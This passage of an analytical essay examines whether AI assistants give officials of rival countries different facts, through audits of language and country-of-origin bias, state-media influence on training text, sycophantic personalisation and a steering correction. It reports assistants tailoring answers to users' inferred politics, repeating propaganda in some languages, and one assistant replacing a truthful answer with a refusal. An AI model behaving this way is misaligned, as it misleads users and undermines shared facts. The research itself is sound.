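1. They find the layer where the history most changes how likely the model is to produce the correct answer. In the Llama model with 8 billion weights, they used layer 25.
2. They train a simple detector to read that layer and estimate the probability, p, that the history is distorting a factual answer.
3. They adjust the layer according to p. A "hard" version subtracts v whenever p reaches a threshold, which restores the layer to its state without the history. A "soft" version adds γ(p − 0.5)s, where γ sets the strength of the correction and s points from the model's typical state on personal questions towards its typical state on factual ones. A "mixed" version uses the soft correction below the threshold and the hard one above it.

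For the Llama model, γ was 3 and the mixed version's threshold was 0.5. If the detector gives a p of 0.3, the correction is 3 × (0.3 − 0.5) × s, or −0.6s, which makes the model rely more on the history. If p is 0.7, the mixed version removes the effect of the history at that layer.

The results for this model, when it received retrieved chats, show the trade-off:

| Version | Factual questions right | Personal questions right |
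|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.8% | 35.6% |
| Soft | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Hard | 80.8% | 25.6% |
| Mixed | 80.4% | 34.8% |

Across all models and methods, the mixed version got between 58.0 and 85.2 per cent of the factual questions right. It also raised the simulated students' accuracy by 7 per cent on average, recovering much of what they had lost.

The method may work less well outside the test. Every question in PFQABench is either personal or factual, so the detector might succeed largely by telling the two types apart. An official can ask a question that is both, such as how a new casualty figure compares with the one in last week's memo. The correction also needs access to the model's internal numbers, so only the companies that run closed systems such as ChatGPT and Claude could add it to them. If they did, two officials who asked the same factual question in the same words should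 get much the same answer, whatever the system had stored about them.

### How far users should be able to push

Companies may not want assistants to give everyone the same answer on contested subjects. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2025 that ChatGPT should be fairly centrist by default but that "you should be able to push it pretty far", according to CJR. He said a user who wanted it to be "super woke" should get that, and so should a user who wanted it to be conservative.

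Altman was talking about political stance, and an assistant could adopt a conservative voice without changing a casualty figure. GPT-5.5 came close to this in Timoneda's audit, where its answers changed with the user on abortion but not on climate change. But companies have not said clearly which parts of an answer may change with the user. Timoneda points out that OpenAI's published rules at the time of the audit required its models not to have an agenda, but did not cover how to treat a user whose politics the system had inferred. The same was true of Anthropic's published account of political even-handedness.

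No audit found so far has tested facts at issue in a live treaty negotiation. The users in these studies were mostly American liberals and conservatives, and the settled facts, such as the causes of climate change, were backed by decades of published research. A developer can easily train a model to give every user the same answer about such facts. For a disputed death toll from last week, an assistant may have only a few conflicting news reports to work from. CJR noted in April 2026 that no study had directly tested how personalisation features affect the presentation of news.

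Researchers could adapt Timoneda's design to fill this gap. They could write scripts in which officials from two delegations each tell an assistant which government they work for, then ask about the same disputed airstrike. If all the scripts were in English, any consistent difference between the answers given to the two delegations would come from the government each official had named.

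## Answers that change with language and country of origin

When an assistant fits its answers to each user, the errors can partly cancel out within a delegation. Suppose ten Israeli officials each get a death toll that is wrong by a different, random amount. If they average their figures, the typical error shrinks to about a third of its size. But if all ten ask in Hebrew and the Hebrew answers run 30 per cent too low, their average will be too low by the same amount, and each official's answer will seem to confirm the others. The Egyptian delegation, asking in Arabic, could be just as united behind a higher number. Differences between languages, or between one country's assistants and another's, are therefore a bigger threat to a treaty than differences between individuals.

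Language doesn't always separate the parties. Many diplomats work in English, and the two Koreas share a language. But on the war in Ukraine, answers in a language tend to match the position of the governments that use it. Chupilkin matched each language's score, which measures how pro-Ukrainian its answers were, to the countries where that language is official. Among 41 donor countries, those with higher scores tended to have given Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation with support for Ukraine in UN votes, across 183 countries, was weaker at 0.38. The differences in score were also small, with the typical country within about 5 points of the average on a 200-point scale.

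A party may also have little choice of assistant. Samokhodskyi (2026), in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, points out that Western companies restrict access to their assistants in countries such as Belarus. This leaves the market to China's DeepSeek and to Alice, from the Russian search company Yandex.

### Training text, search results and developers' rules

People write different things in different languages, and in some languages governments write a good deal of what is online. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million articles from state media in two large collections of web pages that developers use to train AI models. Their category of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. State media supplied 17.8 per cent of the pages in Uyghur, 7.8 per cent in Belarusian and 5.3 per cent in Arabic. The share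 was only 1.0 per cent in Russian and 0.2 per cent in Chinese, because those languages have so much other material online.

From 2013 to 2025, state media always supplied less than 1 per cent of the English pages, but the share of those state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 to 93 per cent. The jump at the end of this period happened mostly because independent broadcasters blocked the programs that collect web pages for AI training.

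Assistants that search the web can also pick up a government's account from the pages they find. Li and colleagues tested this by giving models articles from one country's state media along with questions about disputed territories. The answers moved towards that country's claims, and the effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments write for foreign readers. An official therefore can't avoid the problem by asking in English. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, tested chatbots on the war in Ukraine in five languages, none of them Russian or Ukrainian. According to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*, 18 per cent of the answers cited Russian state-linked sources, though an answer can cite a source without endorsing it.

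Developers also decide how their models should handle disputes between countries. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, includes instructions for generating training examples about sovereignty conflicts. The examples should be balanced, avoid charged language and "fairly represent the country's legal, historical, or strategic claims". If that can't be done safely and accurately, the instruction is to refuse to answer. Two developers in rival countries could both follow these instructions and produce assistants that put different claims first.

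Someone who sees only an assistant's answer usually can't tell which of these causes produced it. Researchers have traced the influence of training text in more detail than that of the other causes.

### From government scripts to assistants' answers

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six linked studies, five of them on China. The researchers first compared the nearly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of training text, with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 200,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. Around 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared so much wording with these articles that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied a common source. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.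 Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword.

Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. These make up about 0.2 per cent of the whole collection, close to the share Li and colleagues found in Chinese by counting pages on state media sites. Counting sites alone may therefore miss most of the text that governments have shaped, because people copy it to other sites.

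Companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers next tested what commercial models had memorised. They took 1,000 phrases typical of state-coordinated media, each 20 words long, and gave the models the first half of each. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus completed 3 to 10 per cent of the phrases almost exactly. They completed these at least as often as common phrases from other Chinese web pages, which suggests that developers had trained the models on the state's wording.

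To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights and very little Chinese in its original data. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on other state-controlled news on similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no change. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

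This experiment shows that state media can change a model, but the effect on commercial models may be smaller. The scripted articles came after nearly all the other training text, and text that comes late in training tends to influence a model more.

The researchers then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. They translated every answer so that the judges could not tell which language it came from. Nine research assistants read pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 and picked the Chinese one as more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they picked it 52.8 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. When AI models were the judges, the figure for questions about China was 69 per cent for Claude Sonnet, 73 for GPT-3.5, 84 for GPT-4o and 88 for Claude Opus.

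The same models also gave more favourable answers in Chinese to questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The researchers also examined a sample of Chinese speakers' political requests to ChatGPT and found that half were for help with writing school essays or work documents. An official who asks an assistant to draft a briefing uses it in much the same way.

Finally, the researchers compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their official language. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus in early 2025. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers about its government were in its own language, compared with English. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly more critical in the national language. The countries differ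 in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that media control is the cause.

The models in these studies are now old, but Waight and colleagues have repeated three of them on newer models for a companion website. Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models had memorised far more of the state media phrases. The correlation with press freedom was also strong, at −0.89 across 38 countries.

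The country where a model is made can matter more than the language. DeepSeek-R1 described China more favourably than GPT-4o did on 99 per cent of the questions, in both English and Chinese. A Chinese official using DeepSeek and an American using ChatGPT could therefore get quite different accounts of China's government even if both asked in English.

In all of these comparisons, a judge picks the more favourable of two answers, and can do so because of a single adjective. The results don't show how far apart the answers are or whether they disagree on any fact. A negotiator could read a flattering description of China's parliament and still get the right figure for China's emissions.

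### Tests on the war in Ukraine

Samokhodskyi, who founded the research group Policy Genome, tested assistants on facts more directly. In January 2026 the group published a study in which it asked six assistants seven questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The questions, such as who shot down flight MH17 and whether Ukraine staged the massacre at Bucha, were about well-documented events that Russian propaganda disputes.

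ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered correctly 86 to 95 per cent of the time and never endorsed Russian propaganda. Most of their other answers presented a clear fact as a matter of perspective. For example, one said that who provoked the war "depends on one's perspective". DeepSeek was entirely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but used the Kremlin's terms in 29 per cent of its Russian answers. Alice endorsed Russian propaganda in 86 per cent of its Russian answers and refused to answer 86 per cent of the questions in English.

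Samokhodskyi also recorded a video of Alice producing a truthful answer about Bucha and then replacing it with a refusal. This is unusually clear evidence that a rule removed the answer, since the model had evidently already produced it. In *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, which describes the method, Samokhodskyi does not try to establish what caused the other results.

With only seven questions, each answer changes a percentage by about 14 points. DeepSeek's 29 per cent represents two questions, and Alice's 86 per cent represents six. The difference between Alice and the Western assistants is too large to be due to chance, but DeepSeek's result might be quite different with another seven questions.

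Assistants from different countries agreed more often in Russia Matters' *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026). On 21 July 2026, this Harvard project put nine questions to Claude, DeepSeek, Russia's Alice, France's Mistral and Ukraine's Lapathoniia. All five called the conflict a war, including Alice, although the Russian government calls it a "special military operation". When asked who had started it, the other four named Russia. Alice at first declined to answer, but replied "Russia" when the researchers asked for an answer in English.

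The answers differed more on who was responsible for the war continuing. Lapathoniia blamed Russia alone, and Claude put most of the blame on Russia. DeepSeek named both Russia and Ukraine, Mistral added the Western countries that supply arms, and Alice declined to answer. The assistants did not always favour their own side. Only Lapathoniia answered that Russia had the advantage in the fighting, while the others, including Alice, described a stalemate or no clear winner.

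The researchers asked each assistant once, with free accounts. They didn't measure how much the answers would vary if they asked again.

### Tests on China and foreign policy

Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 assistants for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They asked about each of ten false claims that favour China in two ways that an ordinary user might, with a neutral prompt and with one that assumed the claim was true and asked for details. The assistants repeated the false claims 33 per cent of the time in Mandarin and 24 per cent in English.

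One claim was that eight million people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach their president. In English, Mistral's assistant said there was no credible evidence of this. In Mandarin, it cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, and said millions had signed. Lin and Blachez think search results explain the difference, because the Mandarin pages that assistants find are much more likely to come from state media.

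Not every assistant showed this gap. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's assistant did worse in English than in Mandarin, while Meta's assistant repeated false claims in 10 per cent of its English answers and 25 per cent of its Mandarin answers. Each assistant answered only 20 ordinary prompts per language, so the difference for Meta's assistant is three answers. NewsGuard's list of assistants includes Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, both old models by July 2026.

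The test is also a poor guide to how often users get false answers in practice, because NewsGuard picked claims that were already spreading and half of the ordinary prompts invited the assistant to agree. A Mandarin speaker who asks about something no government is lying about would presumably see far fewer errors. But the facts that matter to a negotiator may be the ones a government has an interest in distorting.

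*The World According to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ülgen, 2025), a Carnegie Europe paper, compared two American models, a French one and two Chinese ones on foreign policy. Ülgen gave them nine statements and one question on subjects such as NATO, Taiwan and Hamas, and told them to take a firm position. Alibaba's Qwen answered in English that Russia's concerns about NATO's enlargement were "not entirely valid", but called them "reasonable" in Chinese. ByteDance's Doubao stayed close to official Chinese thinking even in English.

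Some of the other answers did not follow the model's country of origin. Answers from Meta's Llama condemned NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo as illegal almost as firmly as Doubao's did, while those from France's Mistral defended it. The models were instructed to take a firm position, which probably made their answers differ more than they would in ordinary use. Most of the prompts called for a judgement, such as whether the United States should go to war over Taiwan. One of the few factual disputes concerned Doubao's claim that NATO had promised not to expand eastward and broken its promise. Two governments negotiating over European security could well disagree about that claim.

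### Disputed territory

Territorial disputes are closer to what treaties deal with. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduces BorderLines, a set of multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories, written in the languages of the countries that claim them. One question is whether Ceuta, a city on the North African coast, is a territory of Spain or Morocco. In the paper's example, a model answers "Spain" in Spanish and English but "Morocco" in Arabic.

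The researchers measured bias on the territories that one country clearly controls. They compared how often a model names the controlling country when asked in that country's language (C) with how often it does so when asked in a rival's language (N). The bias is (C − N)/N, which is zero if language makes no difference. For GPT-4, C was 76.9 per cent and N was 63.2 per cent, so the bias was about 22 per cent. When the researchers told GPT-4 to answer as a UN peacekeeper, the bias fell to about 10 per cent.

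This instruction helped only in some cases. GPT-4 had answered that Crimea belonged to Russia when asked in Russian and to Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. As a peacekeeper, it answered "Ukraine" in both languages. But on the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria, it had answered "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic, and as a peacekeeper it switched to "Syria" in Arabic.

Asking whose territory a place is can also mean asking who controls it or whose claim other governments recognise. Russia controls Crimea, but most governments regard it as Ukrainian, so two officials may get different answers that are both defensible. GPT-4 usually added a note about the other side's claim. The scoring ignored these notes, but an official who read the whole answer would at least learn that the territory is disputed.

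The GPT-4 in this test dates from March 2023. A newer test, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), put ten prompts about Taiwan to 17 models in Chinese and English. Fifteen took inconsistent positions in the two languages, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini scored perfectly in both. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored zero in both, which made it about as consistent as the two OpenAI models. The difference between them came from the developer rather than the language. A perfect score means agreeing with the benchmark's view of Taiwan's sovereignty, which Beijing would dispute, so the scores measure political positions at least as much as knowledge.

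### Death tolls and figures in the news

The 27 per cent gap in death tolls from the opening example comes from an early version of the study. In the published version, Kazenwadel and Steinert report a gap of 34 per cent (±11), which would lower the Hebrew answer from 73 to 66. When asked in the attacker's language, GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny that an airstrike had happened, or to describe an attack by the other side instead. A simpler test on GPT-4 showed the same pattern.

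The researchers also compared the model's figures with Arabic news reports from the days after each strike. GPT-3.5's death tolls were higher than the reported ones in both languages, so its lower answers in the attacker's language were, on average, closer to the reports. The researchers think the model couldn't connect a strike with its death toll, so it gave the toll of a more famous attack or a running total for the conflict. People write more about such deadly attacks in the language of the people attacked, which could explain the difference between the two languages even if nobody deliberately slanted the model.

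Models can give different answers in different languages even on undisputed facts. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) describes a test of four open models, including Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-20b, on plain factual questions. The researchers asked each question repeatedly in several languages, translated the answers into English and found that the mix of answers changed with the language. Some apparent political bias may therefore be due to unreliable recall of facts.

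GPT-3.5 answered from its training data, without searching the web, but an official today would probably use an assistant that can search. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six such assistants over 14 days in February 2026. Each day they wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC stories in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, for a total of 2,100 questions. Many were about details a negotiator might look up, such as how many Islamic State detainees Syria had transferred to Iraq.

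The systems got 88 per cent of the questions right on average, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, got almost 96 per cent. Scores in five of the six languages were within about 2.5 percentage points of each other, but the score in Hindi was only 79 per cent. Systems answering in Hindi often found English pages on the same subject with different details. For example, when asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, they gave the 10 to 12 per cent found in English reports instead of the 7 per cent in the BBC's Hindi story.

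These results suggest that a gap as large as the one in the airstrike study is less likely for well-reported events, at least between languages such as Arabic and Russian. But the questions in each language came from different stories, so the researchers measured the systems' accuracy in each language without comparing answers to the same question across languages.

Multiple choice also made the task easier. When the researchers removed the options for one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87 per cent to about 70. In the invented pact described earlier, private answers had to be right about 80 per cent of the time for joining to be worthwhile, so a drop of this size could matter. However, that calculation assumed the two sides' errors were independent, and in Hindi, at least, systems from different companies often gave the same wrong answer.

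The systems' accuracy fell sharply, to between 19 and 70 per cent, when questions contained a false detail, and the weakest system accepted the detail 64 per cent of the time. An official who has heard a wrong account of an airstrike could easily include such a detail in a question by accident. If each delegation has heard its own side's version, the assistants might confirm both.

### How often treaties need these facts

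Most of the questions in these tests are about opinions or judgements that a treaty can leave out. Governments can limit emissions without agreeing on whether China is a democracy, and the parties to the Antarctic Treaty cooperate without settling who owns the land. Even some of the factual differences would be easy to fix. Lapathoniia gave 2014 as the start of the war in Ukraine, while the four other assistants gave 2022. That difference could matter a great deal for a compensation agreement, but the negotiators would write a start date into the text.

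Policy Genome's questions about Bucha and MH17 matter more, because a peace agreement might have to deal with war crimes. Negotiators can leave the findings to a court, but they first have to agree that there is something for it to examine. That would be difficult if one side's officials kept reading that the other side had staged the killings.

Death tolls are the clearest example of figures that negotiators might use and that assistants have changed depending on the language. The evidence that these figures differ between the languages of a war's two sides comes from GPT-3.5 and a simpler test on GPT-4. Kazenwadel and Steinert warn that they may have picked the conflicts where a gap was most likely, since the two sides speak different languages and airstrike deaths are hard to verify. None of the tests described here compared answers in two parties' languages about the size of a fish stock,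 a country's emissions or the number of warheads it holds.

A ceasefire also depends on where the front line runs. When Russia Matters asked who was winning, Claude and Alice both answered that Russia had gained about 15 square miles in the four weeks to mid-July. Alice attributed the figure to DeepState, a Ukrainian group that maps the war. Alice, the Russian assistant, estimated the damage to Russia's oil refineries at 20 to 40 per cent of capacity, higher than Claude's estimate of roughly a fifth.

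## Evidence that assistants bring people's answers closer together

When an assistant gives an Israeli official a death toll of 73 and an Egyptian official 100, whether it is to blame for the gap depends on what the two would have read otherwise. If one would have got a figure of 20 from a partisan account on social media, and the other 300, the assistant has brought them closer together. Several writers think this is the usual effect, because assistants vary less than the sources people are giving up to use them. If they are right, the second premise is doubtful.

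### Media that pull beliefs together or apart

The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, distinguishes diverging technologies from converging ones. A diverging technology gives people access to more varied accounts of the world, so their beliefs grow further apart. The printing press did this in sixteenth-century Europe by spreading Protestant ideas and letting readers compare contradictory texts. Matthews thinks social media does this now.

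A converging technology narrows the range of views. Matthews's best example is American television news from the 1950s to the 1990s, when there were only three networks. In the mid-1960s, 90 per cent of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of their newscasts. With so few competitors, no network gained much by being different.

Matthews expects language models to be a converging technology too. Companies train them on much the same text, and the models behave much the same way for everyone until a user gives them context. In one of his examples, users of the social network X asked Grok about a video in which an immigration agent shot a driver in Minneapolis. Grok answered that the driver had not been trying to run the agent over, which displeased many conservatives in the thread. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

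His main doubt is about sycophancy, though he guesses that it mostly affects a minority of users who have given an assistant a lot of context. That guess looks too optimistic for matters of opinion, since some of the systems in Timoneda's audit shifted after a few short messages. It fits the audit's results on climate change better, since most of the systems did not shift on that topic.

### Why answers might lean towards experts

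The philosopher Dan Williams argued in March 2026 that social media moved influence from experts to ordinary people, and that language models will move some of it back.

His main reason is commercial. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes him arguing that AI companies hope to profit from selling expert-level intelligence, and that highly partisan or false answers would make the product worse. False answers also expose the companies to lawsuits and bad publicity. A social media company, by contrast, earns money from attention, which divisive posts attract. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, adds that developers build first for businesses that need accurate answers, such as law firms and banks.

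The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* gives some technical reasons why assistants bring people's answers closer together. Newspapers and academic publishers supply a far larger share of the training text than of the internet as a whole, and developers then train models to give answers in line with mainstream expert opinion. The leading companies also hire from the same few thousand researchers, who take similar methods from job to job.

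Williams thinks assistants may also be more persuasive than human experts. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, he says an assistant can answer a person's particular doubts for as long as they like, without getting frustrated or making them feel looked down on. But he calls his thesis "highly speculative" and admits it rests mostly on his own use of the models. He also expects political and economic forces to matter more than any communication technology.

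The commercial argument is weaker in countries where the government decides which answers are acceptable. In 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread what it considers false information about its army, so a truthful answer about the Bucha massacre is a legal risk for Yandex, which makes the assistant Alice. The argument also requires an expert consensus for the answers to follow, and there is rarely one about an event as recent as an airstrike last week.

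### The earlier fear of filter bubbles

People had a similar worry about search engines and social media. In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser warned in *The Filter Bubble* that personalised results would leave each user in a separate world of information. Researchers who tried to measure the effect mostly found it was smaller than Pariser had feared.

In 2013 Aniko Hannak and colleagues had 200 people run the same Google searches and found that personalisation changed about 12 per cent of the results. In 2015 researchers at Facebook studied 10 million American users and found that the feed's ranking system removed about 5 per cent of the news from the other political side for conservatives and 8 per cent for liberals. Users' own choices mattered more. In 2023 Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reported an experiment with over 23,000 Facebook users during the 2020 American election. Cutting posts from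 like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on how polarised the users were.

These results are a reason not to assume that personalised assistants must isolate people. They also weaken Matthews's contrast, because if social media did less to divide people than he thinks, assistants have less division to undo. But the results may not apply to assistants. Two users still share nine search results in ten if personalisation changes only one, but if an assistant gives a single death toll and personalisation changes it, they have no figure in common. The Facebook studies also compared people within a single country, whereas treaties are made between countries.

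### The Financial Times simulation

On 28 March 2026 the Financial Times published an analysis by John Burn-Murdoch that tried to measure how assistants affect political opinion. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), the analysis used data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans.

James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, describes and criticises the method in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models play users. He gave half of them political beliefs drawn from the survey, then had them discuss politics with the main assistants. He estimated each user's final position by combining 80 per cent of their original position with 20 per cent of the assistant's answer. The assistants all moved users away from the extremes, Grok towards the centre-right and ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left.

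Rosen-Birch objects that the 20 per cent figure has no proper basis. Burn-Murdoch took it from research on models that had been told to persuade people, which assistants normally aren't. Nobody has shown that a simulated user's views change as a person's would. Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy.

The objection to the 20 per cent weight is right, but it affects the size of the result more than its direction. If two users start at positions u₁ and u₂ and get answers a₁ and a₂, the formula makes the new gap between them 0.8(u₁ − u₂) + 0.2(a₁ − a₂). The gap shrinks whenever the answers are closer together than the users were, and a different weight would change only how much it shrinks.

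Even quite sycophantic answers can pass this test. Suppose two people stand at 0 and 10 on Timoneda's abortion scale. GPT-5.5's average answers to strongly conservative and strongly liberal users were about 3.6 points apart, so the formula reduces the gap between the two people from 10 to 8.7. If the answers were about 8 points apart, as DeepSeek's were on Catalonia, the gap would still fall to 9.6.

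The bigger problem is that the formula assumes people move towards whatever answer they get. A climate sceptic whose assistant agrees with half of what they say might instead feel vindicated and become more confident. The simulation is decent evidence that assistants' answers are less extreme than many users' opinions, but it can't show that users become less extreme.

*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a Swedish study that supports the first of these points without simulating anyone's change of mind. Researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 issues from Sweden's election campaign and compared the 148,000 resulting texts with the parties' positions. Five of the models usually produced texts near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

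Matthews saw Grok as a sign that even Elon Musk's company could not avoid convergence. This study and Timoneda's audit, which both came after his essay, make that harder to believe. The pull towards the centre seems to depend partly on what a company wants.

### Grok as a fact-checker

Convergence on facts matters more to a treaty than convergence on tax policy. The largest body of evidence comes from X, where users can tag an assistant in a public thread and ask whether a post is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers nearly 1.7 million such requests in English to the AI assistants Grok and Perplexity from February to September 2025.

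In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of professional fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time, and Perplexity's 57.7 per cent. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64 per cent of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through its developer interface agreed with the fact-checkers more often, at a rate not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other.

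Grok and Perplexity agreed on only 52.6 per cent of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6 per cent, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. These answers are far less uniform than those Matthews describes, although people may be most likely to ask both tools about posts that are hard to judge. Users also differed by party, with Republicans more likely to ask Grok and Democrats more likely to ask Perplexity.

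In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading the tools' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded differently. Governments might react similarly to a number from a rival country's assistant, even if it was accurate.

### How varied the answers are

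In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), a team led by the University of Copenhagen, directly measured the variety in AI models' answers. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons and the Falklands War, phrasing each request in 200 ways. They then broke the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

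Their measure of diversity, borrowed from ecology, is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of claims with the i-th meaning. If a model gives four different death tolls equally often, its diversity is 4. If it gives one of them 70 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent each, its diversity is about 2.6, because most users get the same figure.

Diversity rose over about three years of releases in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen. The most diverse model, GPT-5, scored 2,621, while the top pages of a Google search scored 3,110. The search results were therefore at least 18.7 per cent more diverse than the answers of any model tested, and GPT-5 was about 16 per cent less diverse than search. (The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) mistakenly gives the second figure as 18.7 per cent.) Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic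 Diversity in Large Language Models*, similarly found that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones.

This supports the case for convergence, but the trend is toward more varied answers. Answers also varied much more when the researchers supplied the models with web pages, and many assistants now search the web. But answers can vary without conflicting, as when one person learns when the Falklands War began and another learns how it ended. The study therefore can't show how often two people get different answers to a question with one right answer.

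### Knowledge collapse

Some researchers worry that assistants could make people's knowledge too similar. They use "knowledge collapse" to describe a future in which people get most of their information through AI, and AI passes on an ever narrower part of what humanity knows.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use the term for a related danger, in which people stop producing the knowledge that everyone shares. Their mathematical model works like this:

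1. To decide well, people need general knowledge, which is the same for their whole community, and knowledge of their own situation.
2. Making an effort to learn produces both. The person learns about their own situation and adds a little to the general stock, but only the first benefit affects how hard they try.
3. AI gives them good advice about their own situation, so they make less effort. Their decisions improve at first.
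4. The general stock then shrinks. This makes further effort less worthwhile, because people need general knowledge to make sense of their own situation.

If the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort, general knowledge eventually falls to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that people could be best off with advice that is only moderately accurate. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

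Something similar could happen to the shared facts that a treaty relies on. Suppose each country that fishes for Atlantic tuna surveys its own waters, mainly to direct its fleet, and sends the results to the treaty's scientists. If AI forecasts became good enough to direct the fleet, each country could save money by ending its surveys. The scientists would then lose the data they use to estimate the whole stock, even though no assistant had given anyone a wrong or biased answer.

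The model is theoretical and doesn't predict how close any real field is to collapse. Acemoglu and colleagues do cite evidence that people contribute less to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, now that they can ask AI. Another case may be X, where users write short public corrections to misleading posts, called Community Notes. Indicator reports that Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok's launch than the earlier trend predicted. Renault and colleagues also saw a fall in proposed notes, but did not show that Grok caused it.

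### Similar answers and the needs of a treaty

Assistants can increase agreement within each country without bringing the countries closer to agreement. Suppose four Israeli officials privately estimate the airstrike's toll at 50, 70, 90 and 110, and four Egyptian officials estimate it at 70, 90, 110 and 130. All eight ask an assistant in their own language and adopt its answer, which is 73 in Hebrew and 100 in Arabic. Each delegation is now unanimous, but the gap between their averages has grown from 20 to 27. The two sides also no longer share any estimates. Before, both included officials who believed 70, 90 and 110, so an Israeli who believed the toll was 110 could have defended the Egyptian view at home.

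There are also signs of convergence across borders. In an experiment described in The Argument, Kelsey Piper put the same 15 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek and found broadly liberal values in every language she tried. The models in Chupilkin's study leaned towards Ukraine in all 112 languages. But these results are about values and blame. None of the studies described here tests whether two countries' assistants differ less than what people in those countries would otherwise read, which is the comparison the case for convergence most needs.

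People's answers can also converge on an error. Tshilidzi Marwala warns in United Nations University's *The Invisible Handshake* that people who ask a second assistant to confirm an answer may get the same mistake again, because the two assistants learned from similar data. Suppose each assistant answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, they are right about 94 per cent of the time when they agree. If they always make the same errors, that figure stays at 80 per cent. Two governments could still coordinate successfully on a shared mistake, as the earlier example of correlated signals showed, but they might agree a catch limit that wipes out the fish.

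Finally, two people can get the same answer without knowing it. When most American households watched one of three similar newscasts, viewers could assume that their neighbours had heard the same news. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Kotran, but they read its answers separately.

Grok's replies on X are an exception, because anyone reading the thread can see them. A reply can give two officials common knowledge of a figure if both are reading it and each can tell that the other is. *Fact-check?* (2026) found that Grok typically replied within about a minute, and that 84.4 per cent of the 29,294 posts in its sample had no Community Note.

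## How an assistant's answer could reach a treaty

A misleading answer affects a treaty only if it changes what someone does about the treaty. That person could be a voter or legislator whose approval the government needs, an official who drafts the negotiators' briefs, or someone who carries out the treaty or judges whether other countries are keeping it. Researchers have run large experiments on how conversations with AI affect ordinary people's views. The evidence about officials is mostly about how much they use assistants, and any effect through the people who carry out treaties is largely conjecture.

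### What a government can get approved at home

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam compared international negotiation to a game at two tables. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table, and the domestic legislators, ministries and interest groups who can approve or reject the result sit at the other. These domestic groups can't amend the deal without reopening the talks, so they compare it with no deal at all. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the set of deals they would approve. Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

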